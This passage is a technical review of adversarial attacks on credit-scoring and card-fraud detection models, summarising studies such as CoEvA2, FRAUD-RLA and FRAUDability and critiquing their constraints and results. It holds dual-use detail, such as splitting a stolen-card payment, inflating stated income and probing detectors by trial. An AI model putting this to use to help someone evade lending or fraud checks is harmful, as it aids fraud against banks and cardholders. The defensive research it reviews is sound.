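A lender builds the model's input row from the applicant's form, a credit report and its own calculations. Whether the applicant can manipulate a column therefore depends on where it comes from.

### Who controls each field

LendingClub's *Select Auction Listings*, a guide to the data that the lender provides on loans for sale, gives the origin of many of these columns:

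| Source | Examples | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant states it | Annual income, employment, purpose of the loan, address | Write something else |
| The applicant chooses it | Loan amount, term of 36 or 60 months | Ask for a different loan |
| The lender assigns or computes it | Grade, interest rate, instalment, debt-to-income ratio | Influence it through other fields |
| A credit bureau supplies it | Credit score, late payments, open accounts, credit-card balances | Behave differently and wait for the record to change |

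Some fields have more than one source. Home ownership comes from the applicant or the credit report, and LendingClub's credit department can reduce the loan amount an applicant requests. The lender calculates the debt-to-income ratio, but it divides monthly debt payments by the borrower's stated income, so overstating income also lowers the ratio.

### How one change spreads through the row

One of LendingClub's sample listings is a $30,000 loan over 36 months at 10.81% a year, with a stated income of $100,000. The usual formula gives the listed instalment of $979.46. Suppose that the borrower also pays $1,500 a month on other debts. If the interest rate stays the same, a consistent row changes as follows:

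| Change | Instalment | Debt-to-income ratio | Instalment as a share of monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $979.46 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| State an income of $120,000 | $979.46 | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| Borrow $24,000 | $783.57 | 18.0% | 9.4% |
| Repay over 60 months | $649.43 | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Pay off debts that cost $500 a month | $979.46 | 12.0% | 11.8% |

According to documentation of the same data on the R Project website, the debt-to-income ratio leaves out the requested loan, so borrowing less doesn't change it. An attack that lowered the ratio along with the loan amount would produce a row that the lender's software never would.

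The interest rate may change as well. LendingClub's sample loan has grade A5, while another $30,000 loan with grade A4 has a rate of 10.19% and an instalment of $970.69. If a higher stated income improves the grade, it also lowers the rate and the instalment. The instalment formula covers only the effect of the rate on the instalment, and an outsider would have to guess how the lender assigns grades.

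### Which changes make the new decision an error?

Suppose the borrower would default on the $30,000 loan, and the model correctly predicts this. The borrower then changes the application, and the model now predicts repayment.

If the borrower earns $100,000 but states $120,000, their ability to repay hasn't changed, so the new prediction is wrong. If they reduce the request to $24,000, the instalment is smaller and they might well repay the loan, in which case the model is right. It's impossible to tell from the data, which include only the outcome of the original loan. If the borrower pays off other debts, the risk has probably fallen, and a good model should take that into account.

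The usual definition of an adversarial example ignores these differences because it assumes that the altered row keeps the original row's correct class. In the toy example of genetic search, cutting a $10,000 loan to $5,000 counted as a successful attack, although the borrower might have repaid the smaller loan. A feasible success rate on credit data can therefore overstate how many wrong decisions an attack causes, even when every altered row satisfies every constraint.

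The same kind of search can also help applicants. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) draws on adversarial machine learning to explain credit scorecards through *counterfactuals*, which are changes that would have led to a different decision. Some counterfactuals are useful advice for a rejected applicant, such as borrowing $6,000 less, but others, such as stating $20,000 more income than the applicant earns, would require lying.

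An applicant can also manipulate a model without lying. Someone might pay off a credit card with money from a relative, wait for the credit bureau to record the lower balance, and borrow the money back on the card after the lender approves the loan. Every field was accurate when the model scored the application, but the borrower is no more solvent than before.

### How income verification changes the mutable features

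If the lender checks every stated income against payslips, income is immutable for applicants who can't forge a payslip, so they can't overstate it to lower their debt-to-income ratio.

A looser check instead limits the income a borrower can state. If the lender accepts a discrepancy of up to 10%, the borrower in the example can state at most $110,000, which lowers the debt-to-income ratio to 16.4%. The 2021 constraint grammar can express this limit as income ≤ 1.1 × income₀, where income₀ is the true income in the original row.

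LendingClub records whether it has verified the income for each loan, and both sample loans are marked as not verified. An attack on such data should therefore allow changes to income only in rows where it is unverified, which a single list of immutable features can't do. And if the lender verifies income only after the model has scored the application, a false income can change the model's decision without getting the applicant the loan.

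An applicant whose income has been verified can still change the loan's amount, term and stated purpose. The applicant may lie about the purpose, but requesting a different amount or term is legitimate. Verification therefore mainly prevents changes that would lead the model to a wrong decision.

### An attack on a bank's overdraft system

Most experiments on credit use public loan data. In an exception from 2020, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked a system they had studied with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg (*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*). The system scores overdraft requests, which arise when a payment exceeds a customer's account balance. Its model is a random forest of 500 trees with 46 input features, and it was 80% accurate on test data.

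The attacker in this study is a third party who can alter a customer's requests and account profile, which is more than an ordinary applicant can do. Of the 46 features, 16 are mutable. The actual features and rules are confidential, but Ghamizi and colleagues give examples of similar complexity:

- The payment must exceed the account balance, since otherwise there is no overdraft.
- The debt rate must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.
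- A customer's risk level must be a whole number from 1 to 10, and only the bank can change it.

Three attacks that ignored the rules fooled the model on 17% to 80% of requests, but none of their altered rows was feasible. Ghamizi and colleagues adapted one of them to keep immutable features fixed and update dependent ones, but it still found no feasible row that fooled the model. On a smaller public credit dataset, they also tried an exact attack on tree ensembles, which found nothing feasible in 20 hours.

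Their own attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic search and a forerunner of MoEvA2. It gives each candidate row a single score, a weighted sum of four numbers that it tries to make small:

| Aim | Weight |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the constraints | 1,000 |
| Obtain a large overdraft | 100 |
| Fool the model | 2 |
| Stay close to the original request | 1 |

The weights reflect the bank's priorities. CoEvA2 ran for 10,000 generations with 40 candidates in each, starting from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. This took about 24 days, or roughly nine minutes per request. Ghamizi and colleagues also ran versions without one of the aims:

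| Version | Feasible | Fools the model | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four aims | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without staying close to the original | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without seeking a large overdraft | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

The headline success rate of 8.45% counts only overdrafts above 1,000 currency units. For an overdraft of any size, the rate is about twice as high. The attack also has no fixed perturbation budget, so neither figure is a feasible success rate in the strict sense.

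The objective of staying close to the original row has the smallest weight, but without it the search found no feasible rows. CoEvA2 starts from random values for the mutable features, and this objective probably moves the candidates back towards a genuine request. MoEvA2 later avoided the problem by starting from copies of the original row.

### Who reviews the model's decisions?

The bank's system automatically approves requests that look safe and sends the rest to a human expert, who can overrule the model's rejection. This saves work and protects customers whom the model wrongly rejects, but it doesn't stop a successful attack, because an approved request never reaches the expert. The bank finds out only later, when it checks whether the customer has repaid the overdraft.

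A human expert reviews the altered request only if the attack on the model fails. The expert may notice something odd or may approve the request anyway.

### Did retraining solve the bank's problem?

Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest on 4,000 of the adversarial rows, labelled as requests to reject. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 new requests and found no feasible row that fooled the model.

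This is a much better result than Simonetto and colleagues got with a neural network on Lending Club loans. In one of their comparisons, retraining on rows generated by the MoEvA2 attack lowered MoEvA2's success rate only from 97.48% to 85.20%. Retraining on the same number of rows from the gradient attack C-PGD lowered MoEvA2's success rate to 94.90%.

The difference may arise because CoEvA2 raises the overdraft to the highest amount that the system authorises, usually within 200 generations. If the training examples all had huge amounts, the forest could have learned to reject such amounts and little else. That would stop CoEvA2, which weights the overdraft's size fifty times as heavily as fooling the model, but perhaps not an attacker who requests only 2,000. The 4,000 examples also had limited variety, because they came from only about 340 original requests.

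The paper doesn't report how the retrained forest performed on ordinary requests, so the forest may also reject more good customers. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest running it alongside the original model. If the original approves a request that the retrained model rejects, the request is probably adversarial. Sending those cases to an expert would close the gap in the human review.

### Adversarial training in peer-to-peer lending

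On a peer-to-peer lending platform, investors fund loans to individual borrowers. In September 2026, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested whether adversarial training protects the models that such platforms use. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on a subset of about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They then altered the loans in four ways:

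- FGSM (the Fast Gradient Sign Method) takes one large step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.
- PGD takes 40 smaller steps.
- DeepFool repeatedly estimates the smallest change that would cross the decision boundary.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets a tenth of the values it may change to their minimum or maximum, and swaps some categories.

For adversarial training, a fifth of the training rows were altered ones. The table gives the neural network's AUC for ranking repaid loans as safer than defaults:

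| Training data | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | 0.901 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| With PGD rows | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| With salt-and-pepper rows | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| With a mixture of all four | 0.899 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training on rows altered by PGD helped greatly against PGD but not against salt-and-pepper noise. Niewzwaag and colleagues found a similar pattern on loans from another platform, Prosper. They conclude that testing a defence against a single attack overstates its protection, and recommend training on a mixture of attacks.

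But salt-and-pepper noise is a poor substitute for an attacker who has no gradients. It isn't aimed at any particular decision, and it raised the number of loans that the ordinary network classified as defaults from 18,325 to 19,526, so an applicant would gain nothing from it on average. The result shows how well the models tolerate corrupted data, but not how they would perform against a genetic search such as MoEvA2.

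### Why does the defended model do better under attack?

The network trained on rows altered by PGD has an AUC of 0.959 under a PGD attack but only 0.895 without one. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifts the mutable features in a recognisable way, which the model learns to detect.

In the detailed results, the share of repaid loans that each model classifies correctly stays exactly the same under the three gradient attacks, so the attacks evidently changed only the loans that defaulted. Any trace of an attack therefore reveals that the loan defaulted. A real lender wouldn't have this advantage if borrowers who go on to repay also exaggerate their incomes.

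The logistic regression results show another problem. The model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so a step along its own gradient towards "repaid" can never make a loan look riskier. An attack on the defended model should therefore reduce the share of defaults the model catches, but that share rises from 74.5% without an attack to 89.9% under PGD. The researchers probably created the altered loans by attacking the undefended model and reused them to test the defended one.

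If so, the high scores show resistance to an outdated attack. An attacker who knew about the defence would compute a new attack or submit the original application, which the defended model is less likely to flag.

### Which constraints did these attacks enforce?

The gradient attacks could change four numbers: income, the debt-to-income ratio, the credit-card balance and the share of available credit in use. Salt-and-pepper noise could also change the purpose and ZIP code, while keeping each one-hot block valid. Since no attack changed the amount, rate, term or instalment, the altered loans still satisfy the instalment formula.

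Niewzwaag and colleagues describe no constraint that links income to the debt-to-income ratio. Take a borrower with the median income of $64,000 and the median ratio of 16.91%, which implies debt payments of about $902 a month. If an attack raises the income to $80,000, the ratio should fall to 13.5%. An attack that sets it to 10% also removes $235 of monthly payments that the borrower still owes. The table has no column for those payments, so a check of the altered row alone wouldn't detect the error. If the lender computes the ratio itself, an applicant can't produce this row by lying only about income. Requiring income × ratio to stay the same as in the original row would prevent this error.

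Applicants don't report the credit-card figures themselves either. LendingClub doesn't list these figures among the fields that borrowers provide, although Niewzwaag and colleagues call the corresponding Prosper features self-reported. Borrowers can change the figures by paying off their cards, but then the lower predicted risk may be accurate. The attacks also treat every income as mutable, although the data include a column for income-verification status.

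The perturbation budget for FGSM and PGD is a tenth of each feature's range. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million, so a tenth of that range would be about $870,000. The paper removes implausible values first but doesn't give the cut-offs. Even with a cut-off of $250,000, the attack could add $25,000 to an income, which is 39% of the median borrower's income.

These gaps make the attacks look stronger than a real applicant's would be, but other design choices make them weaker. The applicant cannot change the loan amount or term, and the gradient attacks cannot change the purpose. PGD reduces the share of defaults that the ordinary network catches only from 77.3% to 69.7%, a smaller effect than MoEvA2 and the constraint-aware attack in *FraudBench* achieved on Lending Club loans. The drop is a raw result, and the study doesn't report a feasible success rate.

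The models' AUC of about 0.90 without an attack is also surprisingly high. Simonetto and colleagues reached 0.72 on Lending Club loans, and the models in the Prosper experiment reached 0.70 to 0.71. An input column that reveals the outcome could explain the difference. ZIP code, which the models use, may be such a column, but the paper doesn't test this. If it is the cause, the gradient attacks didn't change the most informative column, and the models would look more robust than they are.

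### From experiments to real applicants

Neither study includes an application that someone is known to have manipulated. Ghamizi and colleagues came closest to a lender's working model, but the bank's features and rules are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the altered requests were realistic. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully represent borrowers' incentives or lenders' verification procedures.

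The LendingClub data may already contain false statements, because borrowers reported their own incomes and LendingClub didn't verify all of them. A model trained on these loans has therefore learned how stated income, including whatever exaggeration was usual at the time, relates to repayment. An attack that adds $20,000 to a stated income treats the original figure as true, but the borrower may already have inflated it.

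Research on misreporting could show how much applicants falsify in practice. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Diao, Chen and Huang of misreporting and default on a Chinese online lending platform. But inflating an income in the hope of approval is much simpler than these attacks, which test thousands of combinations or follow the model's gradient, so evidence that applicants lie doesn't show that they can find the rows an attack finds.

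## How can a fraudster evade a transaction fraud detector?

A fraudster paying with a stolen card chooses the amount, the time and the merchant, but cannot edit the card's earlier payments and usually cannot see them. Fraud detectors rely heavily on those earlier payments. Besides the details of the current payment, the input row contains *aggregates*, which summarise many payments in one number, such as the card's total spending over the past day. Some detectors also use aggregates for the terminal that takes the payment. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, give the example of the average number of frauds at a terminal in recent days, which fraudsters and ordinary customers generally don't know.

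### What splitting a payment does to the row

Suppose a card has made two payments in the past 24 hours, of €20 and €40, and a fraudster wants to spend €600. The detector's aggregates cover the past 24 hours and include the current payment:

| Payment | Amount | Count | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | €600 | 3 | €660 | €220.00 |
| First of three | €200 | 3 | €260 | €86.67 |
| Second of three | €200 | 4 | €460 | €115.00 |
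| Third of three | €200 | 5 | €660 | €132.00 |

Splitting the payment into three lowers the amount of each payment and the mean, but it raises the count and leaves the sum unchanged. A rule against payments above €500 would stop the single payment. A rule against a fifth payment within a day would stop only the last of the three, after the fraudster had spent €400.

An attack that edits the row directly might cut the amount from €600 to €200 but leave the sum of this and earlier payments at €660. That row is impossible because the earlier payments total €60, so the sum should be €260. The 2021 constraint grammar can rule it out by requiring that the sum minus the amount and the count both stay as they were in the original row, and that the mean times the count equal the sum.

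These rules make the first of the three payments consistent. They don't cover the second and third because the grammar compares each row only with its own original, while the aggregates in those rows depend on payments the fraudster has just made. A feasible success rate calculated row by row would count the first payment as a full success, although it brings in only a third of the money.

### Carrying a change into the aggregates

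In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, built an attack that changes only the raw fields of a payment and then updates the aggregates to match. They point out that editing an aggregate directly, such as raising a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12, would require moving other payments into the window, which would also change the aggregates of other groups.

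Their method works in four steps:

1. It changes fields such as the location or the network address.
2. It shifts the payment in time and updates the aggregates for the new moment.
3. It changes the amount and adjusts the aggregates. If the card's hourly sum is 1,200 and the payment falls from 100 to 50, the sum becomes 1,150.
4. If the fraudster moves to another stolen card, it resets the card's aggregates, so that the count returns to 1.

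Ratios and other features that depend on the aggregates can be calculated directly from them. The second step is the hardest because a shift in time changes which earlier payments fall within each window. Recomputing every window during training would take too long, so the researchers estimate the result. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop in a month, they look up the average value at the new hour. For small groups, such as one card, they use a regression model trained on payments shifted by between a minute and a week. They dropped the aggregates that this model predicted badly, which did not significantly reduce the detector's ordinary performance. The remaining estimates are approximate, so a shifted row could contain a count of 3.4 payments.

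In place of a distance, Melo and colleagues give each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The method was tested on about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The detector was a boosted-tree model with about 250 engineered features, and the attacker could see its scores. A random search with 500 iterations got roughly 20% to 80% of the attacked payments past the detector, depending on the cost limit. Changing the card was especially effective. A greedy search did better than the random search at nearly every cost limit.

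The researchers then replaced 5% of the frauds in the training data with attacked versions and continued training. They measured how well the detector ranked frauds above genuine payments at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Moderate attacks reduced the original detector's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. This adversarial training prevented most of the damage but lowered performance on unattacked payments by 4% to 7%. The tests used the same search and estimated aggregates as the training, so they don't show how well the detector would perform against a different kind of search.

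### Preparing the attack on a substitute

In 2020, Carminati and colleagues attacked a banking fraud detector using a substitute model they had trained, called the Oracle. According to Lunghi and colleagues, the attacker could freely change two features, the time and the amount. Carminati and colleagues considered a white-box attacker and two attackers with less knowledge. The grey-box attacker knows the detector's features and has a dataset similar to the bank's. The black-box attacker has the similar dataset and the card's earlier payments, but doesn't know the detector or its training data. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) gives the study's evasion rates as 60% to 100%, on two private datasets of real transactions.

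The real detector calculates its own aggregates. To predict them, the fraudster has to see the victim's past payments, for example through malware on the victim's device. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) object that this is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many such attacks are feasible. If the detector also used terminal aggregates, the fraudster would have to control the terminal too.

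An attack can fail if it assumes the wrong alarm threshold. Frauds are rare, so a detector gives most payments a low score, and its operator sets the threshold far below 0.5. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) tested Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the score-based attack ZOO, whose standard versions treat any score below 0.5 as a success. The threshold in the main experiment was 0.192, so an unmodified attack could stop at a row that scored 0.275, even though that row would set off the alarm. All three attacks failed on every row until the researchers gave them the correct threshold, and then all three succeeded on every row.

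The researchers also corrected invalid values, fixed the fields that an attacker cannot edit, and changed the distance measure to discourage changes to fields that a human reviewer would probably check. The table gives the total number of such checked fields that each attack altered. The detector had correctly flagged 82 rows, with 10 checked fields each:

| Attack | Invalid values before correction | Checked fields altered, ordinary distance | New distance | New distance, non-editable fields fixed |
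|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.6% | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 159 | 133 | 153 |

These rows are German loan applications, not payments. Cartella and colleagues report similar results on the IEEE-CIS payments but give no figures. In *FraudBench*, however, a gradient attack on those payments found almost no adversarial examples when it could not change immutable features. The 2021 corrections account for data types and immutable features but not for relations between columns, and the attacks had no fixed perturbation budget, so a 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds.

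Their last experiment is more informative about real systems because it tested a detector in production use. They prepared 44 altered frauds on a substitute model and submitted them to the detector, which gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically approved 6 (13.6%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate runs from about 5% to 27%. The company kept the details of the system secret, so outsiders cannot tell which constraints the six approved payments satisfied.

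### Adding payments to a sequence

Some models read a client's payments in sequence instead of relying only on aggregates. A fraudster cannot change the existing payments but can add new ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested how a few added payments affect such models. Each payment has an amount and a merchant category code, which records the type of shop.

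Their attack, Concat FGSM, starts by adding random payments to the end of the sequence. It uses the gradient of a substitute model to move each new merchant code in the direction that harms the prediction, and then picks the nearest real code. The target model learned from 65% of the data and the substitute from the other 35%. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after the attack. GRU, LSTM and CNN are types of neural network:

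| What the model predicts | Payments added | GRU attacked through a GRU | LSTM attacked through a CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's age group, first dataset | 4 | 47% | 30% |
| Client's age group, second dataset | 4 | 19% | 80% |
| Whether the client will leave | 4 | 46% | 43% |
| Whether the client will default | 6 | 44% | 64% |

The paper states that changing an average of two payments fools a model at least 80% of the time. Its black-box results support this for only one dataset, where a related attack changed 88% of predictions by adding two payments.

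The limit on the payment amount had little effect on the attack's success. With one added payment on the first age dataset, the attack changed 91% of predictions when the limit was 300 and 96% when it was 100,000. Fursov and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the type of shop.

None of these models detects fraud, so the results show only that adding a few small payments to a long transaction history can change a model's prediction. The added payments were also easy to spot. Concat FGSM kept choosing the same few merchant codes, and a separate detector distinguished attacked sequences from genuine ones with at least 99% accuracy. That test used equal numbers of each, but at a bank where attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million genuine clients.

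### Crafting a payment that fits the sequence

Doytshman and colleagues did attack fraud detectors. Their substitute is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence of ten purchases and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the sequence is unusual and the detector raises an alarm. The attack works as follows:

1. It inserts a candidate purchase into the victim's history.
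2. It collects every sequence of ten purchases that contains the candidate.
3. For each sequence, it uses the sign of the gradient to change the candidate's amount, time and type of item.
4. It averages the resulting versions into one purchase.

The update printed in the paper changes each value x to x − εx or x + εx. With ε = 0.5, a €100 purchase becomes €50 or €150. If three of the ten sequences give €50 and seven give €150, the average is €120. The same update would turn item category 11 into 5.5 or 16.5, and the printed algorithm has no step that converts the result to a valid category. It also doesn't update aggregates such as the 30-day sum, which an extra purchase would raise in every later row.

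The data came from an online shop, with 6,405 customers who had made at least 30 purchases each. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the fraudulent purchase. They also trained a model to predict how much money a fraudster could take from each customer undetected, which they call the *fraudability score*. The table compares randomly chosen victims with the 100 highest-scoring ones, for an attacker who has data on 1,921 customers and predicts the scores with a random forest:

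| How the attacker chooses the purchase | Undetected, random victims | Undetected, high-scoring victims | Money per random victim | Money per high-scoring victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.3% | 38.4% | €215 | €574 |
| Predicts the victim's next amount | 36.0% | 58.2% | €245 | €540 |
| Gradient attack, to delay detection | 92.8% | 98.9% | €2,532 | €3,196 |
| Gradient attack, to take the most money | 87.4% | 91.5% | €2,747 | €3,511 |

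The choice of victim greatly affects how well a crude attack works but only slightly affects the gradient attack, which already has little room to improve. Customers with high scores tended to spend irregularly, which gives a detector less of a pattern to compare a new purchase with. Doytshman and colleagues suggest that a shop could calculate the same scores and ask high-scoring customers for a second form of authentication.

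The reported amounts of money are probably too high. The printed procedure inserts a purchase at each possible place in a customer's history, tests each one separately and adds up the undetected amounts. With an average of 32 purchases per customer, that is about 22 separate tests. A fraudster who made all 22 purchases on one account would create a very different history from any that was tested. It is also unclear whether the percentages describe the target detector or the substitute that the attack had optimised against. The results table lists a one-class support vector machine as the target, but the definitions of the measures refer to the substitute.

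### Treating each payment as a trial

FRAUD-RLA needs neither a substitute nor the victim's history. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a payment into three groups: those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as fixed details of the card; and those the fraudster cannot see, such as the aggregates. Each trial has four steps:

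1. The program observes the known features of a card.
2. A neural network turns them into a normal distribution over the controllable features, with an average for each and a covariance for each pair. The covariances let the program learn, for instance, that higher amounts suit certain terminals.
3. The program draws a payment from this distribution and submits it.
4. The reward is 1 if the detector approves the payment and 0 if it blocks it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the network in small steps.

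The program has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked, because it can lose a card when an experiment fails. Unlike the decision-based attacks on other models, it has no query phase before the real attack.

The researchers tested it on simulated card payments, on a public set of real European payments from 2013, and on artificial clusters of points. The detector combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that blocked any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme training values. For comparison, a *mimicry* attack drew payments from a distribution fitted to genuine ones. The table gives the share of approved frauds on the simulated payments, counted from the first trial:

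| Detector | Features the attacker sets | First 300 trials | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All, including aggregates | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | The payment's own features only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All, including aggregates | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | The payment's own features only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

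The rows in which the attacker does not control the aggregates are closest to a real fraudster's situation. In those rows, the attack almost always gets past the neural network but learns very little against the forest. Ordinary test results did not reveal this difference, since without any attack the forest missed 18% of frauds and the network 19%. The network apparently accepts certain payments regardless of the card's history, while the forest gives the history more weight.

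The gap was smaller on the real payments. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter and could not see the rest, FRAUD-RLA got 64% of its 4,000 payments past the forest and 96% past the network, compared with 34% and 26% for mimicry. But on one set of artificial clusters where the attacker controlled every feature, mimicry fooled the forest every time, while FRAUD-RLA fooled it 53% of the time.

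The experiment fixes the unseen features before the program chooses an amount. If an aggregate includes the current payment, as in the splitting example, the chosen amount can be inconsistent with the fixed sum. The detectors were trained on balanced datasets, with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. A bank's detector, which sees far more genuine payments, would have a different balance between missed frauds and false alarms. The attack does not handle categorical features.

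### Why anonymised columns cannot test constraints

The real payments in that experiment come from a widely used dataset. Its publishers replaced most of the original columns with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of those columns, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which features the fraudster could control.

Suppose that a table originally had two scaled columns, the amount a and the number of earlier payments n, and that the publisher released only these mixtures:

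- u = 0.6a + 0.8n
- v = −0.8a + 0.6n

When a fraudster raises the amount by 1, u rises by 0.6 and v falls by 0.8, so u and v have to change together. An attack that raises u by 1 and leaves v unchanged is equivalent to raising the amount by 0.6 and the number of earlier payments by 0.8. That would mean changing the card's history, but nobody can see this without knowing the weights.

The same applies to every other kind of constraint. A payment count is no longer a whole number once it is mixed with other features, and a rule such as "sum = mean × count" can't be applied without the original columns. A method that learns constraints from data could still find patterns in u and v, but nobody could check whether a pattern reflects a rule of the payment system or just the habits of cardholders in 2013. Results on such data can show how quickly an attack learns when it controls few features,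 but not how often it would succeed with feasible transactions.

### What stands in a fraudster's way

In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues listed obstacles that most research on adversarial examples ignores:

- *Delayed feedback.* Investigators may block a card days after the detector approved a payment, so an approval doesn't prove that the payment went unnoticed.
- *Blocked cards.* Stolen cards cost money, and each failed test can use one up.
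- *Unseen features.* The fraudster doesn't know many of the aggregates.
- *One-pass attacks.* Payments arrive in a stream, so the fraudster has to act without knowing what comes next and cannot take a payment back.

The published attacks each deal with some of these:

| Attack | Delayed feedback and blocked cards | Unseen features | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues | Largely avoided by preparing on a substitute | Needs the card's history | Not addressed |
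| Cartella and colleagues | Largely avoided by preparing on a substitute | Assumes the attacker knows them | Not addressed |
| Fursov and colleagues, added payments | Largely avoided by preparing on a substitute | Needs the client's history | Yes, only adds at the end |
| FRAUDability | Largely avoided by preparing on a substitute | Needs the victim's history | No, uses later purchases |
| FRAUD-RLA | Counts every failure, but assumes immediate feedback | Yes | Yes |

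A fraudster needs suitable data to train a substitute detector, and banks rarely release any. FRAUDability's attack also requires information that a fraudster at the checkout cannot have, because it adjusts the fraudulent purchase to fit up to nine purchases that the victim makes afterwards. Feedzai's search would be even harder for an outsider to carry out, since it compares the detector's scores for hundreds of versions of one payment. Feedzai has those scores and uses the search to train a detector.

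Banks also retrain their detectors as customers' habits shift, so a pattern that worked last month may fail today. FRAUD-RLA's 4,000 trials all used the same detector, so they did not test the effect of retraining.

Lunghi and colleagues ask how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. With an unlimited supply, a fraudster could use each card once and wait to see the result. For a limited supply, the results of FRAUD-RLA allow a rough estimate, if the fraudster loses one card with every blocked payment. In the version where the attacker sets only the payment's own features, the neural network would block about 60 cards in the first 300 trials and the random forest about 228. Over all 4,000 trials, the totals would be about 120 and 2,880. These estimates leave out the cards that investigators would block later.
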